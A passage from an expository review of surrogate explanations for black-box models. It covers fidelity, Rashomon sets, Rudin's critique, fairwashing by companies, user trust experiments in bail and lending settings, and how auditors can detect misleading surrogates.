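Lakkaraju and colleagues also checked the reasons directly by using decision sets, whose rules they knew, as the black boxes. On the bail data, by their measure, a ROPE decision set shared 6.2 rules and 15.9 features with the black box, compared with 4.4 rules and 11.8 features for MUSE.

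*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which deals with local explanations, argues that an explanation should depend only on how a model behaves on realistic inputs. By that standard, the surrogate in Theorem 3.1 is fine, because it matches the black box on every real case. This standard is sensible if the reader wants to know how the model treats people like those in the data. It doesn't help a regulator who asks whether the lender uses group membership, or a hospital about to use a model on patients from elsewhere, among whom previously unseen combinations of features may be common.

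### Equally faithful surrogates with different stories

The third rule of the loan surrogate approves people who have had the same employer for ten years. If, among the applicants who reach this rule, those are exactly the people aged 45 or over, a surrogate that tested age instead would agree with the black box on the same 950 applicants. The original surrogate describes a lender that values steady work, while the age-based one describes a lender that favours older people. Researchers call the set of surrogates with near-best fidelity a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

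The surrogate a reader sees can depend on chance. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the random forest that predicted diabetes risk and compared every pair, node by node. Two nodes matched if they were in the same position and tested the same feature with the same cut-off. The table shows the average share of matching nodes for their algorithm and for an older one that generates few cases deep in the tree.

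| Samples | Bastani and colleagues | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Even with 20,000 samples, two surrogate trees for the same forest differed in a third of their nodes. The measure is strict, since it counts a slightly different cut-off as a mismatch, and a different test near the top of a tree can displace every node below it. Some mismatched trees may therefore describe the forest in much the same way.

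Larger samples make the trees more alike, but the trees may still be wrong about which features the model uses. The proof that the trees converge assumes that every node has a single best split. Two features that always agree violate this assumption, because splitting on either brings the same gain. Bastani and his co-authors consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, but features that almost always agree produce near-ties, which may take very many samples to resolve.

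The artificial inputs can help here. The algorithm models the data as a mixture of clusters and draws each feature independently within a cluster, so it generates combinations that the real data lack. With one large cluster, it would draw cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs, and the tree would find the feature that the black box uses, but with many small clusters, most of the correlation would remain.

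*Approximation Trees* (2018) argues that what people learn from a surrogate tree may depend more on the sample used to build it than on the black box. The paper proposed a more stable way of growing trees, but in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022), 100 repetitions of the method on breast cancer data did not all produce the same structure, even though the trees had a depth of only three. This is probably because each split depends on the splits before it, so a chance difference in an early split affects the rest of the tree.

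Black boxes trained for the same task vary in a similar way. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares ten models for each dataset. One feature ranked first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another, although the models were almost equally accurate. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a score called explanation hackability, which is 100% minus the largest share of near-best models in which any single feature ranks among the top few. One could calculate the same score for surrogates. If even the most widely shared feature ranked among the top few in only six of ten equally faithful surrogates, the score would be 40%, and whoever chose the surrogate would have a lot of control over the explanation, including how fair the black box looked.

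### Missing what makes the black box good

Some people read a surrogate to find out why a complex model predicts better than a simple one, but even a faithful surrogate may not show this. In *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh defines a network's linearity score as the R² between its outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. A network that predicted medical insurance costs scored 0.92, which most people would consider high fidelity, but the surrogate did much worse when measured against the true costs.

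| Model | R² for true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network's advantage over the ordinary linear model is 0.09. The surrogate leaves 0.08 of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained, and this remainder can include nearly everything the network learned beyond a straight-line relationship. The surrogate also copies the network's mistakes, which helps explain how it can do worse than a linear model fitted to the true costs. This was one network on one dataset, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

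Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and among the top 10% of incomes, but fell to 0.29 among the bottom 10%. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range, where its typical error was 0.199 larger, but more accurately at the top, where its error was 0.086 smaller. An auditor who watched only fidelity would have noticed a change at the bottom of the range but not at the top, where the network had become less reliable.

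### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people in fields such as criminal justice and medicine should use models that are readable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation could replace the black box, so any explanation people still need must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she holds that a user who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust either the explanation or the model.

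That step isn't justified for an auditor who can run the black box, because they can check whether the outputs agree in any case. Rudin's second point is harder to answer, since even a surrogate with almost identical outputs may use different features. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Such models typically use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could be quite faithful and still include a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black.

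A small example shows how this can happen even at perfect fidelity. A risk tool gives 8 points to anyone under 30 and 2 points to everyone else. In the data, everyone in group A is 40, and members of group B are either 20 or 60. The linear surrogate

$$\text{score} = 8 - 0.15 \times \text{age} + 3 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{group B}]$$

gives all of them the right score. Its reader would conclude that belonging to group B costs three points, although the tool ignores group membership. The three points only make up for the failure of a straight line to follow the tool's jump at age 30.

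Rudin believes that something similar happened to ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused the tool of depending on race. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. They reasoned that people with no criminal record before their current arrest should have the lowest score for their age. If age had a linear effect, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, the general risk score fell by 0.056 for each year of age up to about 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. When the researchers subtracted this curve, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race.

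This weakens ProPublica's conclusion but does not prove the opposite. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, and only the company that makes COMPAS can check their reconstruction. The dispute also does not affect the measured difference between the groups' scores.

Finally, Rudin argues that giving up the black box usually sacrifices little performance, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted recidivism as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) connects this to the Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost equally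 accurate. Variety among these models makes a surrogate's explanation unreliable, but it also makes it easier for a designer to find a readable model to use instead of the black box.

### Replies to Rudin

Some philosophers reply that an explanation can be useful without being true in every detail. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that explanation models compute something different from the black box and sometimes produce different outputs. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact but still helps people understand something about how pressure depends on volume and temperature.

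*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) adds that some simplifications do harm. To save computing time, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so farms got too much of the blame. One accepted standard is to distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan considers three possible rules for testing this. The map rule requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the black box. The elimination rule requires the black box's decision to stay the same when the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. The probability rule requires either of these to hold only with a high enough probability. The surrogate in Theorem 3.1 satisfies the map rule on every real case but breaks the elimination rule, since the black box needs $x_2$. The comparison with the gas law can therefore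 justify leaving out minor factors, but not replacing the main factor with another when the reader wants to know which factors count.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that imperfect explanations can help doctors predict how a model's output would change if the patient's data changed. A surrogate with the wrong features does not provide this benefit, because its reader would wrongly expect a change in $x_1$ to matter and a change in $x_2$ to make no difference.

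Surrogates are easier to defend when they are used to find possible faults that someone then checks. The diabetes tree from Bastani and colleagues classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice that lowered their risk. Patients with no such diagnosis might not know they were in danger. A clinic that relied on the model could withdraw preventive care from patients whose earlier care had lowered their risk.

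The researchers confirmed that the effect shown by the tree was also present in the forest and in the data. A ranking of individual features would not have shown it, because none of the features in this branch were among the forest's 40 most influential. Abdominal pain, for instance, had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk among all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

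Another reply is that many users can't replace the black box. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites the argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. Rudin wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but her examples mostly involve tables of meaningful features. *No silver bullet* also questions her remedy, because there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and even models called interpretable may need explaining.

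Rudin's case is strongest where the company that runs the model has a motive to mislead. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a regulator unwilling to give such a company any discretion has to forbid black-box models and favour readable or otherwise constrained ones. An outside auditor without that power still has to examine the model in use.

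### Testing which features matter

An auditor who can run the black box can change one feature, keep everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. Bastani and his co-authors used this kind of test to check their surrogates' answers about smoking. For patients who meet a condition $C$, such as being a smoker aged 41 or over, they calculated

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C, \mathrm{do}(\text{smoker} = \text{no})] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C].$$

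The "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of selecting patients who already have it. If higher outputs mean higher risk, a negative result shows that the forest predicts less risk when the record is set to "non-smoker". It doesn't show that quitting smoking prevents diabetes, because the test measures only how the model's predictions change.

Two such tests would be enough for the lender with the river. Changing an applicant's group would reverse the decision, but changing the address would not. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes a more general approach, Quantitative Input Influence, which estimates how much each variable or combination of variables contributed to an outcome such as a rejected loan. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, suggests comparing a surrogate's reasons with the black box's by applying the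 same feature-ranking method to both models and counting how many top features they share. Another option is to compare the changes that would reverse each model's decision.

Changing one feature in these tests can create an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the black box's output for that person may mean very little. The tests also work only on features that the model receives as inputs. If a lender's model penalises certain postcodes but never receives group membership, changing an applicant's group will have no effect. This would correctly show that the model does not use group membership directly, but to detect an indirect effect, the auditor would also have to test postcodes and know who lives there.

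## Surrogates built to mislead, and what readers believed

A company can also produce a misleading surrogate on purpose. Suppose that applicants from group B sue the lender, and a court orders it to explain how its model makes decisions. Many rule lists match the model with similar fidelity, and the lender would rather show one in which the two groups do equally well. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in *Fairwashing*, using the term "suing group" for the people to whom the company must explain its decisions. They noted that regulations giving people a right to an explanation don't specify what makes an explanation valid, so a company could comply by providing a misleading one.

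### Fairwashing as a problem

The dishonest company wants the most faithful readable model whose parity gap stays below a cap of its choice:

$$\max_{g}\ \text{fidelity}(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\text{gap}(g)| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $g$ can be any model of the chosen readable type, and $\epsilon$ is the cap. Lowering the cap rules out some models, so the best available fidelity cannot rise.

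In the loan example, two extra approvals in group B narrow the gap by one percentage point, because the group has 200 members. The same change would take eight extra rejections in group A. The table shows the best fidelity that a surrogate of any length could reach under each cap.

| Cap on the parity gap | Fewest disagreements | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points (the black box's own gap) | 0 | 100% |
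| 12.5 points | 25 | 97.5% |
| 5 points | 40 | 96% |
| 0 points | 50 | 95% |

Even the honest loan surrogate matches the last row, so a reader can't tell from the rules alone whether the lender meant to deceive anyone.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that the formula is the ordinary problem of training a model under a fairness constraint, with the black box's outputs in place of true outcomes. If the lender replaced its black box with the surrogate, group B would get loans as often as group A. Using the formula becomes fairwashing when the lender presents the surrogate as a description of its decisions while the black box still makes them.

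A low gap alone proves little, since even a surrogate that approves everyone has a gap of zero. A demonstration of fairwashing is convincing only if the surrogate's fidelity is also high enough for readers to accept.

### The first demonstration

In their 2019 experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues used random forests as black boxes. One forest used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. For each forest, the researchers generated 600 rule lists, discarded those that showed more than half of the forest's parity gap, and picked the most faithful of the rest.

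| Data and groups | Forest's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The income result is the more convincing of the two. That surrogate understates a 13-point gap by 7.2 percentage points, yet it agrees with the forest on nine people in ten. By comparison, the tree that Balagopalan and colleagues fitted to a network trained on census income data, which was not built to mislead, misstated the gap by only half a point. The reoffending surrogate disagrees with its forest on a quarter of the defendants, so a careful reader might reject it. Six rules that Setzu and colleagues produced without intending to mislead agreed with a different forest, trained on similar data, 87% of the time.

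The researchers also ran an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. Being male ranked second for the income forest and last for its surrogate. In the reoffending data, being white fell from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who believed the surrogate was equivalent to the forest and ran the tool on it would have concluded that sex hardly mattered.

Misleading one person at a time was even easier, because the explanation had to match only one decision. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income forest had classified as low earners. Among people with records similar to each woman's, the forest treated men and women differently. For every woman, the researchers found a rule list that gave her the same output as the forest and showed no parity gap among people like her. Companies have a similar choice when they explain a rejection by naming a change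 that would have reversed it. Several such changes often exist, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a company can easily pick one that avoids sensitive attributes.

### Results on more data and other models

The 2021 study repeated the demonstration on four datasets with four kinds of black box, including neural networks and random forests. It measured unfairness by the parity gap and three comparisons of the groups' error rates. The last column below gives the fidelity of logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into a yes-or-no output) that showed less than half of the black box's unfairness.

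| Data and groups | Parity gaps of the black boxes | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 16 to 17 points | above 92% |
| Replies to a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, by age | 9 to 10 points | above 96% |
| COMPAS data on reoffending, by race | 24 to 28 points | above 81% |
| Credit card defaults in Taiwan, by sex | 2 to 3 points | above 90% |

Aïvodji and colleagues report that capping the unfairness reduced fidelity only slightly compared with surrogates fitted without a cap. The credit card result adds little to the case, because a surrogate that halves a gap of two or three points hides very little. The surrogates were also not always short. After the researchers split each category into yes-or-no features, the marketing data had 61 features and the income data 40, so a logistic regression could have that many weights. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh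 and colleagues, eight weights were too many for people to use well. Aïvodji and colleagues also tested rule lists and decision trees, which are closer to what a court could read.

The researchers also checked whether a surrogate fitted to the suing group would fail on other people. In the 2019 study, fidelity was slightly lower outside the suing group. In 2021, surrogates did about as well on people whose data was not used in the fitting. A company could therefore reuse one explanation when more people complained.

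This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the suing group and the test group in these experiments were each a random sixth of the data. Real complainants would mostly be people the model had rejected. If it had rejected all of them, it would have no parity gap among them, and "reject everyone" would be a perfectly faithful explanation. The experiments resemble a regulator's request for an account of all recent decisions more than they resemble a lawsuit.

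Some surrogates also matched black boxes they were not built for. One logistic regression matched a neural network on 95% of the income data, with the difference between the groups' false-positive rates capped at five percentage points. The same regression matched three other black boxes on 94%, 95% and 93% of cases. For some other pairs of models, no surrogate transferred within the cap. When a surrogate does transfer, a company can update its model and keep showing the old explanation. This is also true of surrogates not built to mislead, since changing the model lowers a surrogate's fidelity by at most the share of cases on which the old and new models disagree.

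Because fidelity revealed so little, Aïvodji and colleagues fixed a level of fidelity and asked how low a surrogate's unfairness could go. Fairwashing will fail if even the fairest-looking surrogate at that fidelity shows nearly as much unfairness as the black box, but the risk is high if some surrogates show almost none. The range of unfairness was wider for a neural network trained on the income data than for one trained on the COMPAS data, which fits the finding that high fidelity and low unfairness were easier to combine on the income data.

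In the loan example, with no limit on length, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could show a gap of 0 to 50 points. At 99% fidelity, the range narrows to between 20 and 30 points. A limit of four rules would probably narrow it further, because a list that short can produce few of the possible patterns of disagreement. The range measures how much a company could misstate the gap at a given fidelity, not whether it did so.

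### A question at the bottom of the tree

Discrimination can also be hard to see in a surrogate that reproduces every decision. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that serves elves and ogres. It lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. Three of its six elf customers and two of its four ogre customers earn that much.

Two trees describe this policy exactly. One splits first on species, which makes the treatment of ogres obvious, and the other splits first on salary. The standard tree-growing algorithm chooses the split that leaves the least impurity. Splitting on salary leaves 0.24 and splitting on species leaves 0.30, so the algorithm splits on salary first.

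A regulator who wants a short explanation might cut the tree after one question. The shortened tree predicts approval for everyone with a high salary, and it matches the bank's decision for eight customers out of ten, a fidelity of 80%. The bank approves half of the elves and no ogres, but the shortened tree predicts approval for half of each group, so it doesn't show the bank's 50-point gap.

Wilhelm and Zweig proved that the question about species can be placed at the bottom of a tree of any depth, but the bank's approval rate must stay below a limit that falls as the tree gets deeper. In their setting, an applicant must pass every test, the tests are statistically independent, and nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a loan. If that group makes up a share $s$ of customers, the group question can come last in a tree with $k$ questions only if the bank approves less than $(1-s)^k$ of all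 customers. For a group of 20%, the limit is 64% with two questions and 33% with five. A bank that approved 55% of its customers could not place the question below the second level.

Milder discrimination is easier to hide. In another version, the bank lends to all high earners and no low earners, and treats elves and ogres differently only if they earn a middle salary. With equal numbers of each species, up to half of all customers can be in the middle band before the tree splits on species first.

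Both authors accept that a simple count of approvals by group would reveal that no ogres are approved. Their study had no human readers, so their assumption that people find the salary-first tree less objectionable is plausible but untested.

### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani, whose theorems explain how a surrogate can swap one correlated feature for another, tested readers. They recruited 47 law students, 16 of whom said they knew bail decisions in depth, while the rest said they knew at least a little. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

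The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two features the students wanted. They trained it on records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. One of its rules classified black defendants as risky if they were male and did not pay rent. The model was correct for 83.3% of test cases. Because it consisted of six readable rules, the researchers could show some students the model itself and see whether they objected.

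The researchers also built three surrogates for the model. The first used none of the four features, the second used all four, and the third used only the two the students wanted. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment, and each saw either the model or one surrogate, chosen at random. All read a warning that the explanation showed correlations, not causes. The researchers asked each student, "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

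| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Trusted the model | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 2% to 38% |
| First surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% (7 of 10) | 40% to 89% |
| Second surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% (1 of 10) | 2% to 40% |
| Third surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% (8 of 9) | 56% to 98% |

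The paper gives only percentages, so the counts and intervals are the writer's own estimates. The counts are the best fit to those percentages, although they add up to 40 students, not 41. The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples.

Students' trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. About 15 of the 19 students who saw rules without them trusted the model, compared with 2 of the 21 who saw rules with them. If the features shown had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 100,000 experiments, so the main result is solid despite the small groups. The reasons students wrote down afterwards also support this explanation. Fidelity can't explain the differences in trust, because the three surrogates were within two percentage points of each other in fidelity and the most faithful one earned the least trust.

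Other comparisons are much weaker. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that the third surrogate earned more trust than the first because it included the features the students wanted. With groups of about ten, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a third of the time. They also report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the third surrogate as after seeing the model itself. But only one of the 11 students who saw the model itself trusted it, and if two had, the ratio would have been 4.9.

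Students who read the second surrogate, which named the objectionable features, reacted almost exactly like students who read the model. The experiment is evidence against trusting whichever surrogate a company supplies, but it gives no reason to think that readers ignore one that names such features.

How far the result extends beyond this experiment is less clear. The participants were students, not judges, they answered a single yes-or-no question, and their answer had no consequences. They had earlier told the same researchers that a model should leave out race and gender, which may have made them look for those words. They all judged the same model, which was designed to be distrusted. Without a trustworthy model for comparison, we can't tell whether something specific to these surrogates misled the students who said yes, or whether they would have approved any tidy list of rules that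 left out race and gender.

The third surrogate was also longer than the model, which is strange for a summary. It had eight rules, with 21 conditions inside its outer groups, while the model had six rules and ten such conditions. Both rule sets classify anyone not covered by a rule as "not risky". The paper does not report how many people the rules cover, so some of the 98.2% agreement may come from this shared default.

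In a follow-up, the remaining six students could explore the model interactively. They could ask how it treated defendants of different races or genders, and MUSE would produce a new surrogate with those features in its outer conditions. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model. That is much closer to the result for students who saw the model itself, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from 3% to 56%. The approach also depends on who controls the tool, because a company that wanted to hide its model's use of race could leave race out of the features users can ask about.

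### Later experiments

Later studies are larger, and most measured people's decisions as well as their stated trust in a model. They used explanations of single predictions instead of global surrogates, so they provide only indirect evidence about the bail result.

The closest test of how readers react to particular features comes from Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people to judge whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with help from a model biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down.

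The charts helped people notice the unfairness when gender appeared in them. When the university appeared instead, the charts did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was. This supports the explanation of the bail result, since readers objected to a feature they recognised as improper but missed one that stood in for it. A surrogate that listed the lender's postcode penalty would probably not alarm readers who did not know where group B lived.

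But noticing the problem didn't make people's decisions fairer. In both versions, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Goyal and her co-authors suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. In the university version, participants recognised the unfairness more often and approved more women when they had the charts and were also told about the model's bias and the link between universities and gender.

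*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested explanations altered to make people's decisions less fair. About 900 participants estimated incomes, predicted reoffending, or looked for bias or toxic language in short texts. The alterations changed the scores that supposedly showed each feature's contribution, but not the model's predictions. People who saw the altered scores made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, on one of two measures of fairness in each. They rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the genuine ones.

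Li and Yin also altered the scores to steer people towards decisions that were likely to be correct, and accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. People did not notice anything unusual in that case either.

An explanation can win unearned trust even when everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model's predictions about who would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7% of candidates, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right for 94.8%.

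One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this and charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All of the information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

People with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and they followed it more often when it was wrong. They also reported more trust than the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of the 28 participants raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing. Ratings of the model's fairness differed significantly on only one of four questions, so the effect on trust and agreement is better established than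 that on perceived fairness.

An honest global surrogate would have helped these people a great deal. The whole model can be written as one rule, "if the candidate is a black man, predict a fail", with "pass" as the default. Correll and colleagues deliberately withheld that rule, as a company might.

Language models can write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that over 200 participants trusted such explanations almost as much as explanations of correct answers. The most dangerous ones resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence such as citations or statistics. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that explanations led people to accept more of a language model's answers as correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation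 gave arguments for and against the answer. A lender could similarly list the kinds of applicants for whom its rules fail, although nobody seems to have tested this with surrogates.

### Real cases

No published source seems to document a company that used a surrogate to make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) say only that a company might be tempted to do so. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how dishonest companies could manipulate the data they give to auditors. It treats such manipulation as a risk and tests its methods on simulated data and public datasets.

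Companies have a motive to build misleading surrogates. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes pressure from regulators, boards and customers, and says many organisations now treat plots and model explanations as evidence that their systems behave responsibly.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that fairwashing is rare. A successful attempt would produce a reasonable-looking set of rules with high fidelity, and outsiders could discover the problem only by comparing those rules with the black box's decisions for each group. Even then, they would have to show that the company intended to mislead, because an honest surrogate such as the lender's can hide just as much.

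## How a misleading surrogate can be detected

Suppose an auditor has the lender's four rules and default, the records of the 1,000 applicants, and the black box's decision on each applicant. She doesn't need access to the black box. In the situation Shamsabadi and colleagues studied, customers give the auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the company has to supply a surrogate that explains those decisions.

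An auditor could start with fidelity, but it is a weak signal of deceit. Low fidelity is a reason to reject a surrogate, but it isn't evidence of deceit, because a short surrogate often can't match a complicated model. A misleading surrogate can also have high fidelity. On census income data, surrogates that hid more than half of the parity gap still agreed with their black boxes over 90% of the time.

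Testing a surrogate on new cases may not reveal that it is misleading. Aïvodji and colleagues found that misleading surrogates tailored to one set of people worked about as well on others. Honest surrogates can do worse, as when MUSE lost 15 to 18 percentage points on data from a different place.

### Comparing the two groups' error rates

FRAUD-Detect, a test by Shamsabadi and colleagues, checks whether the surrogate makes the same kinds of mistake in both groups. A surrogate that hides a gap usually has to approve too many people in the disadvantaged group, reject too many in the other, or both. The researchers expect an honest surrogate to have similar error rates in the two groups, because nobody fitted it to favour either.

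The auditor first separates the applicants by group and by the black box's decision, then looks at what the surrogate does with each set.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Black box approves | 480 | 70 |
| Surrogate approves them too (true-positive rate) | 480 (100%) | 70 (100%) |
| Black box rejects | 320 | 130 |
| Surrogate approves them anyway (false-positive rate) | 0 (0%) | 50 (38%) |

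The test adds the complements of these rates, which gives four numbers per group, and measures how far the two lists diverge. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. With $a_1, \dots, a_4$ for group A's rates and $b_1, \dots, b_4$ for group B's, it is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} a_i \ln \frac{a_i}{b_i},$$

where a term with $a_i = 0$ counts as zero. Identical lists give $D = 0$. If $D$ exceeds a threshold that the auditor has chosen, she treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

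For the loan surrogate, only the share of rejections that the surrogate reproduces contributes to the divergence. This share is 100% in group A and 61.5% in group B, so the divergence is $\ln(1/0.615)$, or about 0.49. If the groups are swapped, the formula divides 38% by zero and the result is infinite. An auditor can avoid this by adding a small constant to every count before calculating the rates.

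Shamsabadi and his co-authors tried the test on COMPAS records, census incomes and a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. They fitted decision trees and logistic regressions as surrogates for four kinds of black box (neural networks, random forests and two kinds of boosted model). As they forced the surrogates to show smaller parity gaps, the divergence rose. For trees imitating a random forest on the COMPAS data, for example, halving the surrogate's gap roughly quadrupled the divergence. The largest differences between honest and misleading surrogates exceeded 0.6.

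### Thresholds and false alarms

An auditor sees only one surrogate, with no range of honest and misleading ones to compare it with, so she has to decide how much divergence is suspicious. Shamsabadi and colleagues list average divergences for 5% and 50% fairwashing, which apparently means the share of the gap that the surrogate hides. The table shows their figures for trees that imitated random forests, with the spread over ten random splits of the data. The last two columns give estimates of the errors an auditor would make with a threshold halfway between the two averages, assuming the values follow a bell curve and the spread is a standard deviation.

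| Data | 5% fairwashing | 50% fairwashing | Mild cases flagged | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.149 ± 0.040 | 0.227 ± 0.095 | 16% | 34% |
| Income | 0.154 ± 0.017 | 0.170 ± 0.024 | 32% | 37% |
| Marketing | 0.048 ± 0.013 | 0.054 ± 0.014 | 41% | 42% |

On the marketing data, this is only slightly better than chance. Even on the COMPAS data, the average rises by only about half, far less than the fourfold increase in the example above. The threshold also can't carry over from one dataset to another, because the mildest COMPAS cases score almost three times as high as the serious marketing cases. Part of this difference arises because surrogates for less fair black boxes tend to have higher divergences.

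The honest loan surrogate has a divergence of 0.49, higher than any average in the table. Flagging it as misleading would be correct, because it hides the gap, but its designer didn't intend that. High divergence could also flag honestly designed surrogates that don't hide the gap. For example, a surrogate that wrongly approves 25 people in group B and wrongly rejects 25 others in that group shows the correct gap of 25 points but has a divergence of 0.66. One that wrongly rejects 50 people in group B makes the lender look worse than it is and has a divergence of 1.25.

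The test can also miss a misleading surrogate. If the error rates are equal in both groups, the divergence is zero, but an imperfect surrogate still understates the gap somewhat. A surrogate that approves everyone also scores zero, so the auditor has to check fidelity as well. A company that knows the test can still understate its gap by some amount without being detected. A lower threshold reduces that amount but produces more false alarms.

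The auditor needs to know each person's group, which many lenders don't record. She also needs enough people in each group. If the surrogate wrongly approves 50 of 130 rejected members of group B, a 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 31% to 47%. If she had data on only 13 of them and the surrogate approved five, the interval would run from 18% to 64%.

FRAUD-Detect was designed to compare yes-or-no decisions between two groups using the parity gap. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose this measure partly because true outcomes are often unavailable. To check whether the lender wrongly rejects reliable borrowers more often in one group, an auditor would need a different test and data on who would have repaid.

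### Counting the decisions directly

An auditor who has the decisions and the group labels can find the black box's 25-point gap by counting approvals, without the surrogate. Some regulators instead use the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. The black box's ratio is 35% divided by 60%, or 0.58, while the surrogate's is 1. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* gives 0.8 as a common minimum.

The direct count is the better method for finding out whether the lender approves the two groups at different rates. It requires less information than FRAUD-Detect, has no threshold for divergence, and gives the size of the gap. Comparing this gap with the surrogate's also shows that the surrogate understates it by 25 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues object that a difference between the two gaps cannot reveal fairwashing, because innocent design choices can also produce one. That is true if fairwashing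 means deliberate deception, but innocent choices can also make the error rates diverge, as they do in the loan surrogate.

The surrogate is useful for other questions. It is the company's account of its own model, and an auditor may need to check whether that account is true. She can also use it to choose which records to examine. If she looks at the 50 people on whom the surrogate and the black box disagree, she might find that most live in the postcodes that the black box penalises.

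If the black box rejected everyone who complained, the direct count fails, but the auditor can still use the surrogate to calculate false-positive rates. If all 450 rejected applicants came to her, she would find that the lender's rules approve none of those in group A and 50 of those in group B. She wouldn't know the size of the gap, but she would know that the rules describe the decisions about group B badly.

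### When the company controls the evidence

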